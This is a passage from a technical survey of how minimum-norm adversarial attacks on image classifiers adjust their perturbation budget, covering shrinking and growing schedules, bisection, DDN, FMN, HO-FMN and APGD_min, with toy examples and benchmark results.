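The shrinking budget helped in all three cases, but only by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. The smallest gain is about 27 of the 2,468 test objects. Starting with large steps and gradually shortening them helped considerably more, and shrinking the budget as well added little. Both schedules let the search move further at the beginning, so comparing against an attack with a constant, poorly chosen step size may overstate the value of changing the budget.

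Arya and colleagues chose a starting budget of 2ε as a compromise. The search stays stuck in poor local solutions if the starting budget is too small, and it reaches a solution unlike any that works at ε if the budget is too large.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD_min, an image attack that shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. It therefore belongs with the methods that move the budget in both directions.

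### When the cuts are too large

A large cut can put the projected point so far from the boundary that the attack doesn't recover in time. In the two-pixel example, suppose each stage allows only 10 steps. After a 20% cut from 0.943, the attack succeeds in 8 steps. A 40% cut lowers the budget to 0.566 and moves the point to (0.3, 0.48), from which the attack needs 23 steps. After 10 steps the margin is still about 0.17, so the procedure stops and returns 0.943, almost twice d*, even though a budget of 0.566 was large enough. The warm start saved only 2 steps compared with starting from the original image.

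The stages also get harder as the budget approaches d*, because fewer perturbations within the budget fool the classifier. After a second 20% cut, to 0.604, the attack needs 12 steps and would fail as well. A step limit that works early in the schedule can therefore be too low later.

Procedures that stop at the first failure, such as the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack, are the most vulnerable to this problem. Qin and colleagues' schedule holds the budget constant until the attack succeeds again, so in this example it would take 12 steps instead of 10. Ilyas and colleagues' attack returns to the previous budget and tries a smaller reduction.

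### When the path leads to the wrong region

Small cuts and long stages don't help if the search follows the wrong group of fooling inputs. Let negative values of δ again mean movement in the opposite direction, and let the margin be

m(δ) = 1 − 2δ − 14 · max(0, −0.1 − δ)

This is the one-kink classifier from earlier with a steeper drop on the negative side. It has two fooling regions, one starting at 0.5 and the other at −0.2, so d* is 0.2.

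At a budget of 2, an attack that starts from zero follows the slope in the positive direction and succeeds. Each cut to the budget then moves the perturbation towards 0.5 within the same region. The attack succeeds at a budget of 0.524 and fails at 0.419, as in the example with only one region. The procedure therefore returns a perturbation 2.6 times as large as necessary. At a budget of 0.419, fooling inputs still exist between −0.419 and −0.2, but the attack can't reach them with small steps because the margin first rises to 1.2 at −0.1.

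The warm start makes the procedure fast, but it is also part of the cause. Every stage begins in the region the first stage found, so nothing in the later stages pushes the search toward other regions. Cutting the budget in smaller steps would only bring the answer closer to 0.5.

A different starting point can lead to the better region. If the first stage starts at a random point between −2 and 2, it has a 47.5% chance of landing below −0.1, where the slope leads to the negative region. Repeated 20% cuts would then bring the budget down to 0.215. Attacks that begin with an image of the target class can try several images for the same purpose.

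Random starts can also come after the schedule finishes. For their ℓ2 attack, Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest fooling input found so far. In this example, that means a random point between −0.524 and 0.524, which has about a 40% chance of leading to the better region. Five random starts would all miss that region only about 7% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixels, the starting points that lead to the nearest fooling input may make up a far smaller share of the ball, so a few random starts may well miss them all.

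## Starting with a small budget and growing it

The opposite approach starts with a budget that is probably too small and raises it until an attack succeeds. In most of the early runs, no input within the budget fools the classifier.

### Scanning, growing by a factor and bisecting

Growth by a factor multiplies the budget by the same number after every failure, whereas an even scan adds the same amount. In the running example, where the margin is 1 − 2δ and d* is 0.5, starting at 0.1 with a factor of 1.5 gives budgets of 0.1, 0.15, 0.225, 0.338 and 0.506. The first four runs fail, and the fifth succeeds with a budget about 1% above d*.

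The result is so close partly by luck. If every search finds a solution whenever one exists, the last failed budget is below d*, so the first successful one is below 1.5 times d*. Starting from a budget of 0.09, the search would succeed only on the sixth run, at 0.683.

Bisecting between the last budget that failed and the first that succeeded improves the answer quickly. Here the attack fails at budgets of 0.422, 0.464, 0.485 and 0.496, then succeeds at 0.501.

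| Procedure, starting at 0.1 | Runs | Last failure | Smallest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even scan, steps of 0.03 | 15 | 0.490 | 0.520 |
| Even scan, steps of 0.006 | 68 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 18 | 0.459 | 0.505 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.506 |
| Factor of 1.5, then five bisections | 10 | 0.496 | 0.501 |

The even scan needs almost seven times as many runs as the last procedure for about the same precision. Its runs are also slower on average, because 67 of the 68 fail, and a failed run uses all its iterations.

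The difference grows when d* varies widely between images. Doubling a budget of 0.001 ten times brings it to just over 1, whereas raising it in steps of 0.001 takes a thousand runs to reach 1.

If the first run succeeds, the starting budget was too large, and the search has to lower it until a run fails before it can bisect. When Cinà and colleagues test fixed-budget attacks, they double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then bisect between the two. The local estimate from the margin and its gradient can also supply a starting budget, as in APGD_min, the attack by Scionis and colleagues.

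Bisection can start straight away when all the images have a known maximum budget. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) turned Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack by bisecting each image's budget between 0 and 32/255. Four steps narrow that range to a width of 2/255, and a fifth brought no improvement.

### How one failed search misleads bisection

Suppose bisection starts with budgets from 0 to 2 in the running example, and the first run, at 1, fails to find a fooling input even though some exist within that budget. Bisection then discards every budget below 1 and never tries them again. The next runs succeed at 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Even though every run after the first gives the correct answer, the search converges to 1, which is twice the true distance.

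*Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026) states that binary search is guaranteed to end near some local optimum even when the objective isn't convex. This example shows why that guarantee is unreliable for the budget.

Errors of this kind only make the answer too large, because an attack can check a success but not a failure.

Multiplying the budget by a fixed factor after each failure limits the effect of a single miss. If the run at 0.506 fails even though a solution exists, the next run succeeds at 0.759, and bisection between the two budgets converges towards 0.506. A scan in even steps of 0.006 loses only one step and ends at 0.508.

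The size of a perturbation can sometimes show that an earlier run missed a solution. If a run with a budget of 1.5 returns a perturbation of size 0.9, then a solution existed within the budget of 1 and the earlier run at 1 failed to find it. Bisection can then resume below 0.9. This works only when the attack stops at its first success or shrinks the perturbation afterwards, since an attack that keeps raising the loss tends to use the whole budget.

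### What to keep from a run that failed

The next run can start from the perturbation that failed without projecting it, because it already fits within the larger budget. In the running example, with steps of 0.06, a run with a budget of 0.506 reaches a fooling input in three steps if it starts from the previous perturbation, of size 0.338, compared with nine steps from the original image.

The step size usually needs resetting when the budget grows. Auto-PGD, for example, begins with a step of twice the budget and shortens it during the run, according to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). By the end of a failed run, the step may be too short to make use of the larger budget.

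An attack can also reuse the direction of a failed perturbation. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called AN-PGD, which runs projected gradient descent once, at a single budget. If the result fools the classifier, AN-PGD bisects along the line back to the original image to find where the class changes. If it doesn't, AN-PGD extends the perturbation in the same direction, up to a maximum length, and bisects there. The bisection uses only the classifier's scores, so it takes far less computation than another attack.

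In the one-dimensional example, running this line search after a failed run at 0.3 gives d* exactly. With two pixels, the search can return a longer perturbation than necessary. If the margin is 1 − 2u and the failed perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), extending it reaches the boundary at about (0.5, 0.67), which has length 0.83. Changing u alone would need only 0.5.

Starting afresh is better when the earlier run may have gone towards the wrong region. For example, the classifier discussed above has fooling regions that begin at 0.5 and −0.2, with a barrier near −0.1. A search that starts from zero moves in the positive direction, and if each later run continues from where the previous one ended, the search first succeeds at a budget of 0.506. A random starting point within the budget has a 28% chance of leading to the nearer region at a budget of 0.225, and a 35% chance at 0.338. With one random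 start per budget, the search therefore has about a 53% chance of succeeding before the budget reaches 0.506.

Growing the budget has an advantage over shrinking it here. At 0.225 the farther region is still out of reach, so any successful perturbation must be in the nearer one. If the budget starts large and shrinks, both regions are within reach at the start, and the attack may settle in either. In practice an attack can use the old perturbation as one starting point and draw several others at random.

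### Growing the budget during a Wasserstein attack

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) grows the budget within a single run. It treats an image's brightness as a total mass of 1 and measures a perturbation by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement (mass times distance) needed to turn the original image into the perturbed one. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is therefore a modest change, although it can be very large in the ℓ∞ norm.

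Projecting onto a Wasserstein budget requires solving an optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues solve it approximately and let mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. The resulting point may not be the nearest allowed one, but it is still within the budget. On CIFAR-10, each projection took 30 to 40 inner iterations, at about 0.02 seconds per iteration for 100 images. Repeating a full attack at every budget would multiply that time.

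On digits, the attack starts with a budget of 0.3 and multiplies it by 1.1 every 10 iterations. It stops when it finds a fooling input or after 200 iterations, with a maximum budget of about 2. On CIFAR-10, the budget starts at 0.001 and grows by 17% at each increase, reaching at most 0.53 after 400 iterations. Each time the budget grows, the attack continues from the current perturbation.

The attack can first succeed at a budget more than one growth step above an image's minimal distance, because ten iterations can be too few to find a fooling input within a given budget even when one exists. The budget then grows and the search continues.

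An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 94.7% accuracy to 3% at a budget of 0.1, and a budget of 0.01 was enough to fool it on a quarter of the images. Another network, trained to be provably robust to small ℓ∞ changes, fell only from 66% to 61%.

Wong and colleagues also use a growing budget in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Their training attack is shorter, with at most 50 iterations. For CIFAR-10, the budget starts at 0.01 and grows by half every five iterations, up to 0.38, and the network trains on the first fooling input the attack finds.

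They give two reasons for varying the budget. First, a network trained at one fixed budget may abruptly lose its robustness just beyond it, which they call a "robustness cliff", and training with a range of budgets can extend the protection. Second, a fixed budget can produce "impossible" examples, perturbed so far that it is unreasonable to expect the original answer. If a small perturbation is enough to fool the network on an image, the attack stops there, so the network never has to learn from a much larger one.

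The resulting network had 80.7% accuracy on unchanged images and 76% at a budget of 0.1. These figures show that the training works, but not how much the growing budget contributes, because Wong and colleagues don't compare the network with one trained at a fixed Wasserstein budget.

### Letting more pixels change in stages

The budget can also be the number of values that may change. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, minimise

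loss(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

where ‖δ‖₀ counts the changed colour values, of which each pixel has three, and λ is the price of changing one. The loss is low when the attack succeeds. Homotopy is another name for continuation. The attack begins with λ so high that changing anything costs more than it gains, then lowers λ in stages until the classifier is fooled. Each stage starts from the previous stage's perturbation.

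Within a stage, the attack takes gradient steps and sets small changes to zero. A change within its limits is kept if it exceeds √(2λ/L), where 1/L is the step size. If a gradient step produces changes of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, all three become zero. Halving λ lowers the threshold to about 0.035, so the first change is kept. Halving λ again lowers it to 0.025, so the second is kept too.

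For a neural network the number of changed values may jump after a small cut in λ, or the search may get stuck. Zhu and colleagues add several safeguards:

- To choose the first λ, the attack raises it until one iteration leaves the image unchanged, lowers it in finer steps until something changes, and multiplies the result by a constant.
- Each stage may add only a limited number of changed values. If the previous stage ended with 100 and the limit is 10, the attack keeps the 110 largest changes and sets the rest to zero.
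- If the average change is well below the 0.05 allowed, the attack isn't making full use of the values it has already changed. It then tightens the limit on new ones and runs extra gradient steps on the old ones, with much more weight on fooling the classifier than on keeping the changes small. These steps are meant to push it out of a local minimum.

In tests with targeted attacks, all four methods succeeded on every image. The table gives averages over the target classes:

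| Attack | Values changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Values changed, ImageNet | Seconds, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 23 | 2,706 | 517 |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 0.4 | 10,837 | 71 |
| SAPF | 518 | 100 | 54,743 | 1,590 |
| StrAttack | 546 | 143 | 55,410 | 2,243 |

The homotopy attack changed about 5% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 1% in an ImageNet image. GreedyFool, which selects values with large gradients to change and then drops the unnecessary ones, was the closest competitor and much faster. SAPF and StrAttack have no built-in ℓ∞ limit, so Zhu and colleagues tuned them to keep the average largest change near 0.05, which makes the comparison with those two less direct.

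Lowering λ in stages doesn't explain the results by itself. Without the limit on new values and the extra gradient steps, the attack changed 223 values on CIFAR-10 and 16,343 on ImageNet, compared with 168 and 2,889 for the full version in the same test. On ImageNet, a binary search for λ with the same optimiser changed 13,582 values, so the plain staged method did worse than the search it was meant to replace. The test removed both safeguards together, so their separate effects are unknown.

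### Budgets that change during training

Adversarial training normally uses one budget for every input. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) point out that this can make the network's task impossible. They show a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird with images of deer less than 8/255 away. No classifier can label everything within that distance "bird" and still recognise the deer.

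Ding and colleagues identify another problem. When the training budget exceeds an input's current d*, an update can lower the training loss and also reduce d*. Suppose the margin at perturbation size δ is 1 − 2δ, and an update changes it to 0.4 − δ. At a training budget of 1, the margin rises from −1 to −0.6, so the loss falls, but d* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. At a training budget of 0.5, the same update would have raised the loss, because the margin there drops from 0 to −0.1.

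They measured this effect on 500 training images from CIFAR-10, using an attack to estimate d*. The estimate was below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after training at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA training, their own method. MMA estimates d* for each correctly classified image with AN-PGD and trains on the perturbation it finds if the estimate is below a chosen maximum.

#### Raising the budget for all inputs

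A simpler remedy is to raise one shared budget as training proceeds. Ding and colleagues raised it linearly from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With a final ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, the network reached 58.4% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. Training at 24/255 throughout gave about 10% on both, no better than guessing among ten classes. But under attack at 24/255, both networks scored about 9.7%. The schedule made little difference for final budgets of 8/255 and 16/255.

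Increasing the budget gradually can matter more when the network is already pretrained. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks pretrained on general image recognition without adversarial training and trained them further on a narrower task, such as telling aircraft types apart. With a fixed budget, the networks took many epochs to start learning the new task, and the longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy.

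The schedule keeps the budget at zero for the first 12 of 50 epochs, raises it linearly until epoch 37, and then holds it at the target. With a target of 4/255, switching from a fixed budget to this schedule raised one network's accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% on unchanged aircraft images and from 4.8% to 32.0% under attack.

The experiments covered 30 combinations of six pretrained networks and five tasks. The schedule gave higher accuracy on unchanged images than the fixed budget in all 30, at target budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. It also gave higher average accuracy over budgets from zero to the target in every case. This average is the area under that part of the robustness curve divided by the target. At the target budget itself, however, the fixed budget gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255 and in 2 at 8/255.

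The gradual rise is important, because when the budget jumped straight from zero to the target, accuracy collapsed and recovered only if the jump came early. Networks that were already robust before fine-tuning needed a schedule less, and it often made them less robust. On the aircraft task at 4/255, for example, the schedule lowered one such network's accuracy under attack from 43.3% to 34.8%.

#### A separate budget for each input

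Balaji and colleagues store a budget for every training image. In each epoch, they attack the image with a slightly larger budget than the stored one. If the network still classifies the image correctly, they raise the stored budget. If the attack succeeds even at the stored budget, they lower it. They begin training with the same budget for all images, because an untrained network's predictions are random and would make individual budgets shrink quickly.

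| Data and test budget | Unchanged images, fixed | Unchanged images, individual | Under attack, fixed | Under attack, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The figures are for the smaller networks tested. Balaji and colleagues call the loss of robustness marginal, which fits the CIFAR results but not the 13-point drop on ImageNet at 16/255.

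The evidence for MMA training also weakened later. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA training was no more robust against AutoAttack than standard adversarial training. The paper also criticizes both MMA and the method of Balaji and colleagues for having to search for each budget, and proposes a formula that assigns budgets without extra computation.

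In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also avoid the search. They rank the images in each training batch by the probability the network gives to the correct class, and assign budgets from 4/255 for the least confident to 12/255 for the most confident. The training attack takes a single gradient step, which is fast, but the network can lose its robustness to all attacks except that one.

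One experiment changed the budget for only the four images in each batch of 128 on which the classifier was least confident. Lowering their budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised accuracy on unchanged images by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under projected gradient descent by 0.47. Giving low-confidence images a large budget could make training collapse. The full method reached 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 55.4% for the method it builds on, but it also changes the training labels and adds a smoothing term to the loss.

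## Moving the budget up and down within one run

The attacks in the last two sections take many gradient steps at each budget, often a whole run. An attack can instead change the budget after every step, lowering it if the classifier is wrong at the current point and raising it if the classifier is right. It then spends only a step or two at a budget that is too small. ALMA, described earlier, adjusts the weight on the margin in a similar way.

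### A fixed percentage up or down

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced an attack of this kind for the ℓ2 norm, known as DDN. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to length 1, and take a step of size α along it.
2. Multiply the budget by 1 − γ if the point before this step fooled the classifier, and by 1 + γ if it didn't.
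3. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the new budget exactly, then clip the image to the box and round its pixel values.

The gradient therefore affects only the direction of the perturbation, and the budget sets its length.

Suppose a run on the example with margin 1 − 2δ starts from a perturbation of size 1, which fools the classifier, and γ is 0.05. After 14 cuts the budget is 0.488, just below d*, and the classifier is correct. The budget then grows to 0.512, where the classifier is wrong, and falls back to 0.486. (A run from the original image would first grow the budget to 1.05, and so need 15 cuts.)

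A cut and a growth together multiply the budget by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², here 0.9975, so the successful budget falls by a quarter of a percent each time. Nine pairs later it is 0.5007. The next pair brings it to 0.4994, which is too small, so it grows a second time, to 0.524, and then starts falling again. DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found, so its result after these 33 updates is 0.5007. The shrinking schedule with 20% cuts returned 0.524 after eight separate attacks.

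Rony and colleagues chose γ = 0.05 because 100 cuts of 5% take the budget from 1 to about 0.006. A change of that size to one pixel value rounds to a single step of 1/255, the smallest change an image file can store.

### Why a budget that is too small does little harm

The two-pixel example, with margin 1 − 2u, shows what happens when the direction also needs to improve. Suppose a run starts at (u, v) = (0.52, 0.4) with steps of 0.1. The gradient step raises only u, while the rescaling shrinks both pixels.

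| Step | Budget | u | v | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.656 | 0.520 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.524 | 0.338 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.521 | 0.282 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 0.233 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.190 | No |
| 5 | 0.561 | 0.535 | 0.169 | Yes |

At step 4 a fooling input exists within the budget, since d* is 0.5, but the perturbation misses it because some of its length is still wasted on v. DDN then increases the budget by 5% and continues, just as it would if the budget were infeasible. The perturbation's direction still improves as the budget rises, because v keeps falling.

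A miss here raises the budget by only one step, and later steps can return to the same budget with a better direction, whereas a single miss in the earlier bisection example doubled the answer. This method also has no quantity like the multiplier in an augmented Lagrangian method, which builds up during a failure.

The rule also means that DDN needs no penalty weight. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. DDN rescales the gradient, so the large changes in gradient size that cause problems for penalty attacks don't affect it.

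The original comparison used 1,000 images from each dataset. It counted a failed attack as the distance to a plain grey image.

| Attack (2018 results) | Median ℓ2 size, digits | Median, CIFAR-10 | Median, ImageNet | Gradients per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 iterations | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 iterations, fixed c | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 | 48 |
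| DeepFool | 2.291 | 0.150 | 0.266 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 1,000 |

On ImageNet, 100 iterations of DDN took about 10 minutes for all the images, compared with more than 35 hours for the long Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool had the lowest median perturbation size, but it failed on 1.5% of the images and its mean was higher than DDN's with 1,000 iterations. DDN's rounding of pixel values may explain part of the gap. The ranking is out of date because it omits most later attacks, but the results show how much computation the search for c had been using.

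DDN's speed also made it practical for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN perturbations kept 67.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a well-known robust network. However, the ℓ2 test favoured the DDN-trained network, because the other had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Estimating the budget from the margin

DDN needs a starting budget and works only in ℓ2. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues removes both limits. It starts with δ = 0 and a budget of zero, and each of its K iterations runs as follows:

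1. Compute the margin m at the current point and its gradient g.
2. Compute the current rate γ_k, which falls from γ₀ to nearly zero over the run.
3. If the classifier is correct and the run has had no success yet, set the budget to ‖δ‖ + m/‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the gradient.
4. If the classifier is correct but the run has succeeded before, multiply the budget by 1 + γ_k.
5. If the classifier is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then multiply the budget by 1 − γ_k, or lower it to the size of the best perturbation if that is smaller.
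6. Move the perturbation against the gradient, scaled to ℓ2 length 1, by a step size that also decays.
7. Project the perturbation onto the budget and clip the image to the box.

Line 3 adds the local estimate of d* from the first section to the distance already covered. This brings the budget close to the boundary in one step, whereas DDN would increase it by 5% at a time. After the first success, a correct classification probably means that the budget is only slightly too small, so line 4 increases it only slightly.

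On the curved margin 1 − δ − 10δ², FMN with an initial step of 1 first jumps to δ = 1, where DeepFool stopped, and then begins cutting the budget. If the rate stays near 0.05, the budget first drops below d* (about 0.27) after 26 cuts, then moves back and forth across the boundary.

The rate follows a cosine curve:

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

where γ_K is the final rate. It falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. By the last steps, the budget moves by about a hundredth of a percent at a time, so the run settles much closer to the boundary than a constant 5% would allow.

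Line 7 uses the projection described earlier for the chosen norm. FMN leaves a perturbation unchanged if it already fits the budget, whereas DDN always rescales it to the full size of the budget. Pintor and colleagues found DDN's approach unsuitable for other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels, because it hinders the search for a good direction.

FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first runs ten steps of bisection between that image and the original to get near the boundary, then continues as above.

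#### What the comparison measured

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four digit classifiers and three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 1,000 images from each dataset. Its competitors included DDN, FAB and BB, a gradient attack that begins at a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary. The table gives the median size for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on DDN's perturbations, when each attack used one group of settings for all images:

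| Norm (2021 results) | FAB | BB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | not tested | 32 | not applicable | 16 |
| ℓ1 | 20.48 | 17.13 | not applicable | 9.52 |
| ℓ2 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.029 | 0.029 | not applicable | 0.024 |

Most of FMN's lead disappeared when every attack used its best settings for each image. The ℓ1 medians were then 8.79 for FAB, 8.62 for BB and 8.26 for FMN. In ℓ0, BB was slightly ahead, with 13 changed values to FMN's 14. FMN's main advantage on this classifier was therefore that it worked without careful tuning.

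It also converged quickly, coming within 10% of its final result on the same classifier after 7 to 37 queries, depending on the norm. It needed far more queries on some digit classifiers, up to 631 in ℓ1. In ℓ2, DDN took less time per query on every model because it does not compute a distance estimate.

A separate test on two ordinary ImageNet networks compared FMN with projected gradient descent at fixed budgets. At an ℓ1 budget of 1, FMN fooled the networks on 38.4% and 39.8% of the images, while projected gradient descent fooled them on 31.4% and 30.4%. In ℓ∞, FMN was ahead on one network and level on the other. Projected gradient descent used a constant step size in this test, so FMN's decaying step size may account for some of its lead.

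The more recent benchmark by Cinà and colleagues allows every attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scores each attack by how closely its robustness curve matches the best result of all attacks combined, with 100% for a perfect match. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD with a search over budgets both scored 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. DDN took 278 seconds and Auto-PGD took 709. In ℓ0, σ-zero, an attack designed for that norm, scored 98.4%, and FMN came second with 85.3%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still lists DDN among the four attacks that most consistently beat the rest.

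### Starting without a budget and tuning the rest

FMN ranked outside the top five for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 in that benchmark, and its developers had found this norm difficult. Mura and colleagues designed HO-FMN to improve FMN's performance on it. They removed the distance estimate and began with an infinite budget, so the budget does not limit the perturbation until it first fools the classifier. Computing the estimate requires the gradient of the margin, which means an extra backward pass if the attack optimises a different loss. In preliminary tests, the estimate had sped up the first steps without changing the final result much.

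HO-FMN also scales the gradient differently. An ℓ2 step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018, so the original FMN needed initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 in ℓ∞. HO-FMN instead uses the sign of each gradient entry, which moves every value by the same full step.

The rest of the method is automatic tuning, in which HO-FMN tries 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule on each classifier. For each combination, it runs 32 trials on a batch of 128 images. The first eight trials use settings spread across the allowed ranges. For the other 24, HO-FMN uses a statistical model fitted to the results so far to choose settings that should give the smallest median perturbation.

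The tests covered nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and three for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of the three top-ranked combinations lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original FMN did. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top combination lowered it by 1.9 to 2.6 points more. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN also beat Auto-PGD on 10 of the 12 classifiers.

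The result against Auto-PGD is weaker than it sounds because, on CIFAR-10, it compares the best of three HO-FMN attacks with the better of two Auto-PGD attacks, with both chosen on the test images. The HO-FMN combination ranked first in tuning beat the better Auto-PGD attack on four of the nine classifiers, tied on one and lost on four. On ImageNet, that combination won on all three classifiers, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

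The time saving is clearer for a whole robustness curve. On one batch of 128 images, HO-FMN reached a median perturbation of 0.053 in about 5 seconds, while five steps of bisection with Auto-PGD took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. Tuning a single combination took another 263 seconds, so HO-FMN saves time overall only after about 20 batches.

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of HO-FMN, tuned FMN on nine robust classifiers but left its budget rule unchanged. With the margin as the loss, average robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 64% and 68%, close to AutoAttack's 64%. With cross-entropy it was between 83% and 96%, which made the same classifiers look much harder to fool. Cross-entropy can't fully explain the gap, because a combination that uses it is among the top three on two of the nine CIFAR-10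 classifiers in the later HO-FMN study. Both studies predate 2025 and cover only ℓ∞.

### Turning Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack

Auto-PGD with bisection is accurate but reruns the attack at every budget it tries. APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, moves the budget up and down within one run. The multi-ε version of Auto-PGD also changes the budget during a run, but only downwards and to a value fixed in advance.

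APGD_min sets its first budget with FMN's estimate, the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. It shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation found so far after a success, and enlarges it after a failure. As in FMN, the rate of change decays along a cosine curve.

The other changes adapt Auto-PGD's step size. A step chosen for one budget may be too long for a smaller one, so APGD_min multiplies the step by the same factor as the budget. If the budget falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a step of 1 becomes 0.8 and is still twice the budget. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step and restarts from the best fooling input found so far, so it takes the shorter steps near that input rather than a worse one.

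These are the only changes for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ1 version also keeps two features that Croce and Hein designed for that norm. Its steps change only some of the pixels, and it projects exactly onto the intersection of the budget and the box.

Scionis and colleagues give no separate score for APGD_min, so its advantage over Auto-PGD with bisection is unknown. Indirect evidence comes from their attack ensembles, each with 12,000 queries, where APGD_min gets 9,000 in ℓ1, 7,500 in ℓ∞ and 2,900 in ℓ2. FMN gets 1,000 in ℓ∞, 300 each in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and none in ℓ2. DDN also gets none in ℓ2. The selection is based on what an attack adds to the others, so an attack that is strong alone can receive no queries if others find the same perturbations.

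### Where adjusting the budget fails

Moving the budget can't correct a search that heads for the wrong part of the boundary. In the classifier with fooling regions that start at 0.5 and −0.2, FMN's first estimate is 0.5, and the budget stays near that value for the rest of the run, although d* is 0.2.

Other starting points can help, and the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues rely on them heavily. APGD_min uses 7,000 of its 9,000 queries in ℓ1 for runs from random starting points.

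Gradients can also be too weak or noisy to give a direction. On a digit classifier trained for provable robustness, FMN's median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.94 even with the best settings for each image, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps, and that averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image might help. The distance estimate is also unreliable in a flat region, because dividing by a tiny gradient gives a very large budget.

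If the rate decays too soon, the budget stops shrinking before it reaches the boundary. In the curved example, FMN's first budget is 1 and d* is 0.27. With a starting rate γ₀ of 0.05 and only 20 iterations, the remaining cuts bring the budget down to about 0.65. With 50 iterations it reaches 0.30, and with 100 it crosses the boundary before the run ends. With a starting rate of 0.3, the budget crosses the boundary after only five cuts, even in the 20-iteration run. DDN's rate is constant, so its budget can still move by 5% at the last step, but it never settles.

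Some runs never fool the classifier because FMN's first-phase rule sets the budget exactly at the estimated boundary, so a slightly low estimate leaves the classifier correct. For example, if the margin is 1/(1 + δ) − 0.5, which flattens as δ grows and reaches zero at δ = 1, the successive budgets are 0.5, 0.875, 0.992 and 0.99997, approaching 1 but never passing it. Even with the linear margin 1 − 2δ, where the first estimate lands exactly on the boundary, the run fails because FMN counts only a negative margin as a success, and at zero margin the next estimate adds nothing to the budget. In a network, rounding errors and sideways movement will usually push the point across the boundary, but the rule does not guarantee it. An unbounded first budget, as in HO-FMN, avoids the problem.

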